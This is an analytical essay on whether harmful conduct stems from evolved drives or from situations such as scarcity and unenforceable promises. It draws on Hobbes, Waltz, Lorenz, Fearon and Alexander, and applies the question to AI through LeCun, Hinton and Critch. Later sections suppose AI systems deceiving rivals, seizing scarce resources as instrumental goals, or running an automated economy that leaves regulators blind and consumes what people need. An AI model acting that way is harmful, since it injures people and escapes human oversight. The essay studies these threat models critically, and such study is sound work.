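# Is Harmful Conduct Driven by Biological Drives or by the Situation the Agent Is In

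## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Philosophers have long asked why people injure, rob and dominate one another, and biologists, psychologists and political scientists now study the question too. In one group of explanations, people harm others because they inherited fear, hunger and a desire for rank from ancestors whom these motives helped survive. In another, the cause is the agent's situation, such as a shortage of food, a rival nobody can trust, or the lack of anyone to enforce a rule. Most writers think both matter but disagree about how much.

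The disagreement matters in practice for artificial intelligence, since a machine need not have any evolved instincts. The practical question is whether harmful conduct would disappear in an agent without them. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador have argued that harm comes from such instincts. If they are right, an agent built without those instincts should have little reason to dominate anyone. If harm comes mostly from the situation, leaving the instincts out will help much less.

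### The terms and the four questions

*Harmful conduct* is action that injures, robs, deceives or coerces others, whatever the motive. Suppose two households share a well and have agreed on how much each may pump in a day. A household that pumps extra water at night robs its neighbour, whether the person at the pump is greedy, worried about the vegetables or following a timetable. The definition leaves out motive because, if harm required malice, a machine without malice could never do any, and the question would be settled by definition rather than by investigation.

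A *drive* is a built-in motive, such as fear, hunger, thirst or the wish for rank, that an agent has before it reasons about how to satisfy it. The wish to have the best garden in the street may also be a drive. A *disposition* is any stable tendency to act in a certain way, whether it comes from evolution, learning, training or a prompt (the written instructions an AI model receives). Someone whose parents taught her never to take what belongs to others has a disposition that is not a drive. The *situation* is everything outside the agent that bears on its choice: resources, rivals, rules, orders, penalties and the actions available. At the well, it includes the water level and the neighbour's pump. The situation also includes institutions and scarcity. An *institution* is a lasting set of rules with some means of enforcing them, such as a village committee that reads meters and fines people.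 *Scarcity* means there is too little of a resource for all agents to get what they need or seek, as in a dry summer.

Suppose one household goes abroad and leaves its pump to an automatic controller with a single setting, a target for soil moisture. The controller has a goal but no thirst, pride or fear. The claim worth testing is that harm requires motives of the kind evolution gave to animals. If the controller's target also counted as a drive because it is built in, "harm requires drives" would mean little more than that an agent with no goals does nothing, which nobody disputes.

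Four separate questions hide inside the original one:

- Are drives necessary for harm, so that it stops when they are absent?
- Are drives sufficient, so that an agent with them does harm wherever it is?
- Is a bad situation necessary, or do some agents do harm amid plenty and under good laws?
- Is a bad situation sufficient, so that any agent in it does harm?

One counterexample would refute the strict version of each of these claims. A single night of overpumping by the controller would show that drives are not necessary, and one thirsty household that keeps to its share would show that they are not sufficient. Hardly anyone defends the strict claims, and the current dispute is about rates. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gives an example in *Man, the State and War* (1959). His desire for a million dollars does not cause him to rob a bank, but if banks were easier to rob, such desires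 would lead to many more robberies, even if some people would rob and others would not whatever the police did. Waltz calls the robber's desire and boldness "efficient" causes, which set off a particular act, and weak policing a "permissive" cause, which lets acts of that kind happen.

### Two tests

Two comparisons can separate the agent's contribution from the situation's. One changes the agent but keeps the situation, with first a person and then the controller running the pump at the same well in the same drought. The other follows the same person as the situation changes, from a wet summer to a dry one or from before the committee installs a meter to after. Combining them gives four cells. The figures below are invented and show the number of nights in a hundred on which each agent takes more than its share.

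| | Wet summer | Dry summer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Controller | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 35 | 20 |

A *main effect* is the difference one factor makes, averaged across the other. Here the main effect of the situation is 30 nights (35 minus 5) and that of the agent is 20 (30 minus 10). The two factors also have an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Drought adds 40 nights for the person but only 20 for the controller.

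Changing one cell can remove either the interaction or the main effect of the agent. If the controller overpumped on 40 nights in a dry summer, drought would add 40 nights for both agents and there would be no interaction. If it overpumped on 60, both agents would average 30 and the main effect of the agent would be zero. The choice of agent would still matter, because the controller would be the safer of the two in wet summers and the more harmful in dry ones. Someone who observed the controller only in wet summers would wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

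Real comparisons are seldom this clean, because agents partly choose their situations. A family inclined to cheat, for example, may prefer a house with no meter. Situations also change agents. After ten dry years a household may have learned to overpump, so when the rain returns, both the household and its situation are different. Software makes comparisons easier in one respect, since an experimenter can run identical copies of a program in different situations and erase what each copy learned.

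### Shared causes and heritable traits

A cause that everyone shares cannot explain why people differ. Everyone needs water, so the need for water cannot explain why one household overpumps and the next does not. *Man, the State and War* applies this reasoning to nations. Human nature may have caused the war of 1914, but by the same token it caused the peace of 1910. Since it did not change in between, citing it does not explain why war broke out when it did. In *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism*, the political theorist Joseph Clarkson (2025) finds the same reasoning in Jean-Jacques Rousseau. On this reading, people are aggressive in some contexts and not in others, so an invariant human nature cannot be the cause of their aggression.

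That inference does not rule out human nature as a cause. A fixed nature can include conditional tendencies, such as a readiness to fight when cornered, that produce different conduct in different situations. A shared cause can also be necessary. Oxygen does not explain why one house burned and its neighbour did not, but neither would have burned without it. Waltz concedes that human nature is a cause in this sense, since entirely different men would not need political control. Nobody could test that claim in 1959, but people can now build artificial agents with a different nature and observe what they do. Comparisons among human beings cannot provide this test because all human beings have the drives.

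Heritability is the proportion of a trait's total variance within one population that is genetic variance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* uses height as an example. Identical twins share roughly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so one way to estimate heritability is to double the difference between the two groups' correlations. If the correlations are 0.95 for identical twins and 0.55 for fraternal twins, the estimate is 2 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.8. If the method's assumptions hold, genetic differences account for 80% of the variance in height among those twins. It would be a mistake to conclude that genes supply four fifths of any one person's height, or that a better diet would leave everybody's height unchanged.

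The geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), a reprint of a 1974 essay, that even a trait with a heritability of 1.0 can change completely after a simple change of environment. Otherwise, he noted, nobody could ever treat an inborn error of metabolism. Suppose three households overpump the well on 30, 40 and 50 nights a year, and genes account for all the differences between them. The committee installs a meter, and each household cuts back by 30 nights, to 0, 10 and 20. The differences between households are unchanged, so heritability is still 1.0, but the average has fallen from 40 nights to 10. So evidence that aggression is heritable doesn't show how far a new institution could reduce it.

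Lewontin also explains why it makes little sense to ask what percentage of a single harmful act came from the drive and what percentage from the situation. If two men each lay bricks for a wall, we can count each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. We can compare outcomes across agents and situations, but the answer depends on the range we sample. In the invented table, the gap between person and controller is 10 nights if every summer is wet and 30 if every summer is dry.

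### The social dilemma

Situations can lead to harm without any ill will. In a *social dilemma*, each agent gains by harming or exploiting others, yet all lose if all do so. The standard two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma, which the well illustrates. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to household A and the second is its value to household B.

| | B keeps to its share | B overpumps |
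|---|---|---|
| A keeps to its share | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A overpumps | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Household A does not know what B will do, but overpumping (or "defecting", in the jargon) is better for A either way. If B keeps to its share, A gets 5 by overpumping and 3 by keeping to its own share. If B overpumps, A gets 1 by overpumping and 0 by keeping to its share. The same holds for B, so both overpump and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping to their shares.

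This reasoning doesn't depend on fear, hunger or rank. Two controllers that ranked the outcomes by the same four numbers would reach the same outcome. But the numbers must include everything the agent cares about, so dispositions still matter. If A has a conscience that takes 3 points off any outcome in which it cheats, overpumping yields 2 or −2, against 3 or 0 for restraint, and A keeps to its share whatever B does. A 3-point fine changes the situation instead of the agent but has the same effect, as does any penalty above 2 points.

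The dilemma also depends on the agent having a use for the extra water. A controller whose fair share already meets its moisture target gains nothing by taking more from a neighbour who keeps to the agreement. If the neighbours will meet again, they can answer cheating with cheating, which may make restraint the better choice. Situations can also produce conflict in other ways between agents who would both prefer to avoid it. In the political scientist James Fearon's model, for example, war results from private information and unenforceable promises.

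### Hobbes, Rousseau and Waltz

Thomas Hobbes made much of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*. He says people attack for gain out of competition, for safety out of "diffidence" (distrust), and for reputation out of glory. Because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or in league with others, nobody is secure without a common power, and striking first becomes a reasonable defence. Hobbes adds that some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, which forces others who would be content with little to expand as well. Glory therefore looks like a drive, while competition and distrust need little more than incompatible goals and no one to keep order. Hobbes says that people who lock their chests accuse mankind as much as he does, and that the passions are "in themselves no sin". A century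 later, in *A Dissertation On the Origin and Foundation of the Inequality of Mankind* (1755), Rousseau replied that Hobbes had given natural man passions that only society produces. Rousseau's first humans live scattered, want little and feel compassion, and a man driven from one tree can go to the next. Rivalry comes with dependence and property, and ends in a state of war. Clarkson describes Rousseau's method as changing how close people live to one another while holding their biology and psychology constant, which is the second of the two tests carried out in the imagination. Rousseau applies the test imperfectly, because his people acquire foresight and vanity along the way, so their psychology has changed by the time they fight.

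Waltz asked a narrower question, where to look for the causes of war, and sorted the answers into three "images": human nature, the internal structure of states, and the system of states, which has no authority above it. He took the third mainly from Rousseau, and illustrates it with Rousseau's stag hunt. Five hungry men agree to trap a stag, but when a hare comes within reach of one of them, he grabs it and lets the stag escape. He acts partly from hunger and partly from the thought that if he stays at his post, the next man may not. States are in a similar position, and one may attack a neighbour now for fear of what that neighbour could do in ten years. Waltz thought the third image explains why wars recur, but that the immediate causes of any given war lie in the acts of particular people and states. In his preface to the 2001 edition, he still held that explaining outcomes takes both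 the situations of states and their individual characteristics. *Man, the State and War* draws two warnings for reformers. If an effect has two or more causes, removing one will not permanently end it. Working on one cause while neglecting the others can also make matters worse. Hitler, for example, grew more belligerent as the Western democracies grew more inclined to peace. Similarly, in the payoff table, a household that becomes scrupulous while its neighbour keeps cheating raises the neighbour's payoff from 1 to 5.

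## The case that evolved drives are the source of harm

Glory is the hardest of Hobbes's three causes of quarrel to trace to the situation, because some people keep fighting for rank when they are safe and well fed. Those who blame evolved drives explain this by saying that inherited motives persist where they no longer help anyone. Writers applied this reasoning only to fights and wars among humans until they began to worry about intelligent machines, when they extended it to agents without inherited motives.

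### Aggression as a spontaneous drive

The zoologist Konrad Lorenz gave the idea its best-known biological form in *On Aggression* (1963). He defined aggression as the instinct to fight members of one's own species, and he thought it was mostly useful. For example, a stretch of coral reef may support only one fish of a given kind. A brightly coloured fish there ignores other species but rams any newcomer that looks like itself, which spreads the fish out. In other animals, fighting favours the strongest mates, protects the young and settles a ranking order that keeps the peace.

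Lorenz also claimed, more contentiously, that aggression arises spontaneously, without provocation. In *Aggression And The Conflict Helix*, the political scientist R. J. Rummel calls this a hydraulic model, in which aggressive energy builds up as hunger does. If something blocks that energy, the animal turns on a substitute or whoever is nearby, and if nothing provokes the animal, it looks for a provocation.

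Lorenz's evidence included an account of a common mistake among aquarium keepers, which the *British Journal of Psychiatry* quoted in a review of *On Aggression* (1967). The keeper puts several young fish in a tank to let them pair off. The first couple to form attacks all the others, and the keeper removes the victims out of pity. A few days later the female of the couple is dead, torn to pieces. Lorenz's remedy was to house two couples in one tank with a glass partition between them, so that each fish could threaten the neighbour of its own sex. When weed clouded the glass, a male would start to bully his mate, but once someone cleaned it he went back to his harmless quarrel with the neighbour.

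This is the second of the two tests, with the same fish in changed surroundings. As Lorenz's theory predicts, the fish remained aggressive after their rivals were removed. But whether a mate was harmed depended on the state of the glass, and the female that died was in a tank she could not escape, so even in Lorenz's own example the drive alone did not determine the injury.

Lorenz thought the same drive operates in people, with worse results. Wolves can kill one another easily, and they have evolved a strong inhibition against biting a rival that offers its throat. Humans can hardly kill with their bare hands, so they evolved only weak inhibitions, but they have since invented weapons that work at a distance, where a victim's surrender has less effect on the attacker. Lorenz thought any attempt to breed aggression out, forbid it or remove its triggers would fail, and he recommended self-knowledge,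 friendships across national lines, and outlets such as sport. He wrote that reason and moral responsibility give people the power to control their animal inheritance, provided they acknowledge it.

The hydraulic model, in which aggression builds up like water behind a dam, is poorly supported. If it were correct, violent sports should leave people calmer. According to an article in Psychology Today, many studies have found that people are likely to become more violent after watching or playing such sports, and there is no evidence of the build-up. J. P. Scott (1968), in *That Old-Time Aggression*, objected that Lorenz treated the spontaneity of aggression as self-evident, whereas a physiologist would want to see the chemical and physical changes in the body that produce it. Rummel reports a consensus among Lorenz's colleagues that aggression results from an animal's disposition, environment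 and social structure together.

The quarrel was also political. The historian Dagmar Herzog, in a 2015 lecture also titled *On Aggression*, describes how warmly West Germans received the message that everybody is aggressive, not only Germans. The student New Left hated this message and held that society encourages violence and that people would change if society did.

### The lust for power

Hans Morgenthau, the leading "classical realist" in the study of international relations, used drives to explain politics and war. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948) he wrote that all men share the drives "to live, to propagate, and to dominate". Zoran Kovačević (2025), in *Ideas of Darwinism in the Theory of Hans J. Morgenthau*, finds two roots of conflict in Morgenthau's work. One is selfishness, which leads to conflict because people need food, shelter and security, and what one person wants, another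 already has or also wants. The other is the *animus dominandi*, a desire to maintain, extend or display one's standing over others beyond what survival requires. Morgenthau seldom appealed to evolution directly, though he noted that zoologists had found a drive to dominate even in chickens and monkeys.

Enough food and security for all would remove most of the conflict that comes from selfishness, but it would not satisfy the desire to stand above others, because only one person can be first. Of the two roots, the lust for power is therefore the better candidate for a cause of harm that lies in the agent. An agent indifferent to rank would have no reason to compete for it. However, Kovačević also reads Morgenthau as holding that people seek power because it secures scarce resources. On that reading, an agent with no lust for power might still want it as a means to those resources.

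Waltz's objection to explaining particular wars by human nature applies here too, though Morgenthau partly allowed for it. He saw domestic and international politics as the same struggle for power, modified by the different conditions in each.

### The Seville Statement

In 1986 more than twenty scholars from several disciplines jointly rejected biological explanations of war at a meeting in Seville. UNESCO endorsed their statement three years later, as J. Martin Ramirez recounts in *Why a Statement on Violence?* (2014). *The Seville Statement* rejects five claims as "scientifically incorrect": that people inherited a tendency to make war from animal ancestors, that genes programme violence, that evolution selected for aggression more than for other behaviour, that humans have a "violent brain", and that instinct or any single motive causes war. It does not name Lorenz. Routledge, which publishes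 his *On Aggression*, says the statement appears to condemn his work, but does not assume that he thought war inevitable.

The arguments in the Seville Statement vary in strength. Some cultures have gone centuries without war, and others have fought often in one period and not in another, which is evidence against an instinct for war that operates regardless of conditions. The Statement also argues that natural selection cannot already have pushed aggression to its maximum, because breeders who select for aggression quickly get hyperaggressive animals. The inference is fair, but the same result shows that genes affect aggression, which is in tension with the Statement's remark that violence is not "in our genes". The signatories also had a political aim, and said openly that they hoped to counter pessimism during the UN's International Year of Peace.

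The last proposition is the most relevant to machines. The signatories argue that modern war depends less on emotion than it once did and more on obedience, planning and the calculation of costs. If they are right, an agent that never felt anger could fight a war, provided it followed orders and could plan.

### Intelligence without instincts

LeCun and Zador need much less than Lorenz did. Aggression doesn't have to build up like water, and war doesn't have to be inevitable. They need only show that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and that intelligence does not bring it along. Their argument, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), has four steps:

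1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means but not the goal, and it no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do.
2. Animals try to survive and reproduce because natural selection built these goals into their nervous systems. Among our primate ancestors intelligence was also key to gaining rank, which is why people now confuse it with the wish for rank.
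3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.
4. An AI system will therefore lack the urge to dominate unless someone builds it in, and will serve whatever goals people give it.

LeCun and Zador expect people to turn AI into weapons, and they worry about lost jobs and failures in critical systems. They think even a world war fought by superintelligent robots is possible, though humans would command the robots and we would have "only ourselves to blame". But they rule out a machine that decides on its own to take over.

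LeCun and Zador argue that intelligence and dominance-seeking are separate, partly by pointing to other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, and males occasionally fight over females. They infer that dominance-seeking is more closely tied to testosterone than to intelligence. The comparison shows that an intelligent animal need not seek dominance. It is less clear that the difference lies in the animals' drives, because the sexes also face different situations. For example, LeCun and Zador note that only the strongest male elephants get to mate.

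LeCun later drew a similar argument from human society, in a social media post reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*. He argued that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and that the drive to dominate varies from person to person and has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". He expects AI to surpass people in every domain and still work for them, like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". In his view, humans would remain the "apex species" because they are the ones who want to be on top.

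The psychologist Steven Pinker complained in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that stories of AI takeover project the psychology of domineering men onto intelligence in general. He saw a sign of this in how few prophets of AI imagine it developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to rule anyone. His complaint helps explain why people find such stories natural, but it doesn't settle whether the stories are false, since people can fear something for bad reasons and still be right.

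The employees LeCun cites all have human drives, so they are a poor guide to how a capable agent without those drives would behave. Their deference also depends partly on their situation, since the boss controls their salaries and can dismiss them. And wanting to be on top is not enough to get there, because chimpanzees compete for rank too, yet people decide what happens to their forests.

### Building better drives

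Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, draws a different lesson from the same biology. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes his 2025 talk at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. Hinton argued that keeping a superintelligent system permanently subservient will not work. He proposed the relationship between a mother and her child as a model, because the child guides the more intelligent mother through her care for it. He wants researchers to make machines more caring as well as smarter. He also thinks countries could cooperate on this, because they all want AI to support people rather than replace them.

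LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of "objective-driven AI", a design he has advocated for years. It could act only to achieve the goals people give it, and only within hardwired guardrails. Some guardrails would be broad, such as empathy and subservience to humans. Many would be simple rules, such as not running people over or not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares these built-in objectives to the instincts and drives of animals. He notes that evolution gave parents an instinct to protect their young and that, as a side effect, many species also care for helpless members of other species.

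Both men therefore expect an AI system's built-in motives to decide how it treats people, but they disagree about the default. Hinton does not trust a superintelligent machine to stay obedient, while the 2019 article treats the absence of bad instincts as reassuring in itself. In his reply to Hinton, LeCun goes further than the article, because he now wants good drives put in as well as bad ones left out. With his kitchen-knife rule, he also in effect concedes that a robot can do harm without a bad drive. A robot that cuts someone while cooking has no wish to dominate and may have no motive beyond finishing the meal, but it has still done harm by the definition used here, and LeCun thinks it needs a rule to prevent this.

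Using maternal care as a remedy could also cause harm. Lorenz described parents that attack neighbours and predators to defend their young, and he knew of no species capable of friendship that lacked aggression. A machine devoted to one group of people might be dangerous to everyone else, so it matters a great deal whom it would regard as its children.

LeCun still holds the same conclusion. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says AI systems will work as "a staff of diligent research assistants" and "we will still be their boss", even if they are better at research than we are. He reasons there that people use these tools to help themselves and will keep choosing what the tools work on. He also says the kind of system he hopes to build would have a model of how the world responds to actions and, given a target state, would search for a sequence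 of actions that leads there. Such an agent has no biological instincts, but it has a goal and can find unexpected ways of reaching it.

### The missing premise

The argument from evolution establishes, at most, that AI lacks one source of harm. A house with no gas supply is safe from gas explosions, but faulty wiring can still burn it down. To conclude that AI will not try to take control, LeCun and Zador must also assume that evolved drives are the only, or at least the main, source of such conduct. The first step of their argument, that intelligence can serve any goal, gives some reason to doubt this, because pursuing some goals hurts people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pressed LeCun on this point in a 2019 public exchange that Bengio also joined.

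The third step also has a gap. Training can give an agent goals and habits, as natural selection does, so an AI that didn't evolve might still acquire similar ones. However, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think that the selection AI undergoes resembles the breeding of docile domestic animals.

LeCun answers the first objection by saying that people will write the goals and can write limits into them. He adds, in the post quoted by The Decoder, that AI is not designed to fight for the same resources as humans, and that survival and reproduction are not its primary goals. These replies are reasonable, but they make the argument depend on whether people can specify goals and limits well enough and whether AI and people will compete for resources. The first is an engineering question, which evolutionary history cannot answer, and the second is a question about the situation.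 Data centres already use electricity, land and water that people could use for other things. The well controller from the previous section also needed its neighbours' water in a dry summer, though it had no wish to fight them.

A more modest version of the view survives these objections. Its proponents could grant that an agent without evolved drives would sometimes do harm, but argue that it would do so far less often than a person in the same position, because it would have no grudges or pride and would stop once it had what its task required.

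The strongest evidence against this view would be harmful conduct by a program that learned nothing from human text and that nobody rewarded for attacking, outranking or outliving others. If such a program robbed its rivals when a resource ran short, evolved drives would not be necessary for harm. If it did so about as often as people do in a comparable shortage, the modest version of the view would also be hard to defend. LeCun and Zador's position would be much stronger if such programs kept to their share even when taking more would have served their goals. Misconduct by a language model is harder to interpret, because the model learned from the writing of people who have the drives, and a defender of the view could reply that it acquired the instincts from the text.

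## The case that competition and scarcity produce harm in any agent

Hobbes named competition, distrust and glory as the causes of quarrel. Political scientists have built theories of war on the first two that assume almost nothing about human nature. If these theories are right, even the modest version of LeCun and Zador's view is hard to defend, because an agent with no grudges or pride would often attack when a person would.

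### Arming without ill will

Waltz developed his third image, the system of states, into a full theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their agreements, which political scientists call anarchy, so each state has to look after itself. Waltz assumes only that states want to survive, though some may also want an empire. A peaceful state next to an armed one must arm or find allies, or risk losing territory or independence. States with very different governments and ideals therefore come to behave alike, partly because they copy successful ones and partly because careless ones suffer. Waltz borrowed this reasoning from economics, in which a firm in a competitive market has to keep its costs down whether its owner is greedy or generous.

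He also compares the problem to a bank run. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw their money does best to withdraw hers first, even if she knows that the bank would survive if everyone left their money in. If she doesn't withdraw, she loses her savings and the bank still fails. A run can therefore happen even if none of the depositors are greedy.

In a later essay, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz rejects only the assumption that an innate lust for power is enough to cause war. He also notes that historians have used the balance of power in different ways to explain wars. Many blame the First World War on two closely matched coalitions, and many blame the Second on the failure of some states to form a coalition that could match Germany's.

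Arming causes a further problem, which the political scientist John Herz named the *security dilemma* in 1950. A state that makes itself safer can make its neighbour less safe without meaning to. Guns bought to defend a border can also fire across it, and the neighbour cannot be sure what they are for. The neighbour buys guns too, and both states end up poorer and no safer. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the severity of the problem depends on the weapons. If defence is easier than attack, and each side can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, the same states, with the same intentions, can protect themselves without alarming each other.

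### Why fight when a deal is cheaper?

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that earlier theorists had not explained why states that arm themselves go on to fight. Under anarchy nothing stops a state from attacking, but that doesn't explain why attacking would be worthwhile. Both sides take losses in a war, so both should prefer to agree in advance on a division that reflects their chances of winning. Fearon imagines two players who can split $100 by agreement or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

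Fearon's model excludes states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, so neither Lorenz's spontaneous aggression nor Hobbes's love of conquest can cause war in it. Fearon finds three other possible causes.

One is private information. If both players feel sure of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. They could correct the mistake by telling each other what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight. If A demanded less whenever B said it would fight, B would always say so, and A would learn nothing from it. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders already expected "some blustering" from St Petersburg, and they discounted the warning.

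Hiding strength can be just as useful. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. An agent can gain from this kind of bluffing and concealment without disliking its rival, and because both are deception, they are harmful conduct as defined here even if no war follows.

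Fearon is less convinced by a second cause, a prize that the rivals cannot divide. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War was about which prince would take the Spanish throne, which two princes could hardly share. Yet rivals can usually compensate each other or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that the problem in such cases is that rivals cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. A coin toss for the throne would spare both sides a war, for example, but the loser could still start one afterwards.

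### A promise that nobody can enforce

Fearon's remaining cause of war is an agreement that one side will later have reason to break. It is the most important cause for machines because it can lead to conflict even when neither side is ignorant or mistaken. The following numbers are invented, but the structure follows his model of preventive war.

Two sides, A and B, share a prize of 100 in each of four periods. Either can start a war, which costs each side 10 and gives the winner the whole prize for every period that remains. B has a 0.5 chance of winning now, but only a 0.1 chance from the second period on, perhaps because A is about to finish a new fleet. Both sides know all of this.

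If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190. If it keeps the peace, the most A can give it in the first period is the whole 100. From the second period on, A could expect 0.9 × 300 − 10 = 260 by fighting, so A will not accept less than 260 of the remaining 300. That leaves B at most 40 later and 140 in total, so B fights.

The war leaves both sides worse off, because it is worth 190 to each and an even split of the 400 would give each 200. A would promise B half of every prize, but from the second period on, keeping that promise would give A only 150, while breaking it would give at least 260. B can foresee this, so it attacks to avoid the poor terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects A to attack. As in the well example, the calculation includes no anger, fear or wish for rank.

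Large shifts in power are dangerous in this model, but small ones need not be. Suppose A scrapped part of its fleet, so that B's later chance of winning was 0.4. B could then count on at least 0.4 × 300 − 10 = 110 later. Adding the 100 that A can hand over now gives B at least 210, which is more than 190. Fearon notes that a rising state can therefore have good reason to limit how much stronger it becomes. He also cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. This is one historian's reading of a few wars, but it suggests that the problem also arises outside models.

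The same lack of enforcement matters when striking first gives a large advantage. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. For two states, A and B, if the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10, no peace is stable once A's chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher when A strikes first than when B does.

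### Firms and software

Competing firms can also do damage that all of them regret. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by $1 a month, so together they wipe out their own profits. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone installs one, everyone earns $700. Then one farmer, Steve, switches his filter off. He earns $999 while the others earn $699, so they begin to copy him. By the time four hundred farms have stopped filtering, Steve earns $600, less than when everyone filtered. A pact among all the farms has the same problem, because each farmer does best if everyone else signs and he doesn't.

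The fish-farm story is a social dilemma with a thousand players. Alexander adds that competition removes whoever holds back. He imagines rats on an island with plenty of food, some of which spend their time making art. Once the population reaches the limit of the food supply, the rats that search for food instead of making art leave more descendants, until no artists are left. This can happen without any rat changing its mind or wanting to win, whereas each fish farmer chooses to pollute. Alexander uses "Moloch", a name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for systems that no one can leave on their own, even though everyone in them may hate them.

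Tighter competition removes scrupulous agents faster. A farmer who keeps her filter on earns $700 minus $1 for every farm that has switched off, so she stays in business until seven hundred others have done so. Until then, nothing forces her to pollute, though she earns less than the farms that have switched off. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that niceness can triumph if they are only 95% selfish. If being 95% selfish means valuing a neighbour's dollar at five cents, that is not enough on this lake. Switching off gains a farmer $299 and costs the other 999 farms $1 each, which she would count as about $50. She would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about thirty cents to keep the filter on for their sake. But people who care even a little about their neighbours may find it easier to agree on fines, which would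 change this calculation.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch applies similar reasoning to a future economy run by software. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to continue whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead, and anyone who stops to look in a window will hurry to catch up, but the group still arrives. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, says that in such cases roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcome better than the particular agents who fill them.

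In Critch's main story, companies buy software that does managers' work. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind, so nearly all of them hand more decisions to the software. Automated firms in mining, construction and other industries begin to trade mostly with one another, and people get many cheap goods while regulators lose track of what is happening. Eventually the firms use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which people need and machines do not. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up instead of being bypassed, and both versions end the same way.

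Critch also imagines two countries that deter each other with systems for detecting an attack. In one version, a system malfunctions and retaliates automatically. In the other, it gives false information to human officers who have orders to retaliate. Everyone dies in both versions. This comparison applies the first of the two tests by changing the agent and keeping the situation the same, but Critch wrote the results himself. Stories like these can show that an outcome is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

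The agents in the main story are also partly to blame. The companies' real objectives are opaque products of their training that only loosely amount to "maximizing production". If the software served its owners well, it isn't obvious why it would let them run out of air, since they and the owners of every rival firm would want it to stop. A defender of Critch could answer that each board gave up checking its software's decisions because checking lost contracts, and that no board could safely start again alone. That is possible, but it would mean the boards had failed for years to reach an agreement that all of them wanted. Critch recommends both giving agents strong preferences against harming humanity and reducing the competitive pressure on them.

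### How much wanting is enough?

These numbers, like the payoffs at the well, already reflect what the agents want. If A and B do not care about the prize, every number in the calculation above is zero except the cost of war, and neither has any reason to fight. So the situation alone does not produce harm, and "any agent" is too strong. Even Fearon, who says that distrust arises from "the situation", describes the situation as a structure of preferences and opportunities. In this report's terms, the preferences belong to the agent and only the opportunities belong to the situation. His gunslinger example clearly depends on preferences, since each gunslinger would most like to kill the other.

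Defenders of the structural view can grant all this and reply that their view requires only weak, ordinary wants. A state needs to want to survive and a fish farmer needs to want an income, but neither has to enjoy hurting anyone. We can use the four-period example to check how weak the want can be. In the table, B's chance of winning again falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and both sides value the prize equally.

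| Value of the prize in each period | Cost of war to each side | What B expects from fighting now | Most B can get from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 190 | 140 | War |
| 8 | 10 | 6 | 20.4 | Peace |
| 8 | 1 | 15 | 11.4 | War |

When the prize is worth only 8 and war still costs 10, A can keep the peace just by letting B have the first period's prize. But if the cost of war falls to 1, B attacks for the same small prize. Whether agents fight depends on how much they want the prize relative to the cost of fighting, so even a faint preference is enough to cause harm when that cost is low.

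This weakens the hope that machines without instincts will be harmless. Fear of pain and death is a drive, and it is also a large part of what deters people from war. A program that feels no pain, and whose owner can restore it from a backup, may have much less to lose. Removing greed and pride from an agent should make it safer, but removing fear as well could make it readier to fight. Penalties that matter to the program, such as losing resources it needs for its task, could restore some of the deterrent.

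The structural argument also depends on the agent wanting something its rivals want. An agent that already has enough, like the well controller in a wet summer, has no reason to take more. LeCun's reply that AI is not designed to compete with people for resources is therefore a serious objection, because if he is right, AI lacks that want. His reply would fail if machines came to want resources as instrumental goals, meaning as a means to whatever else they were pursuing.

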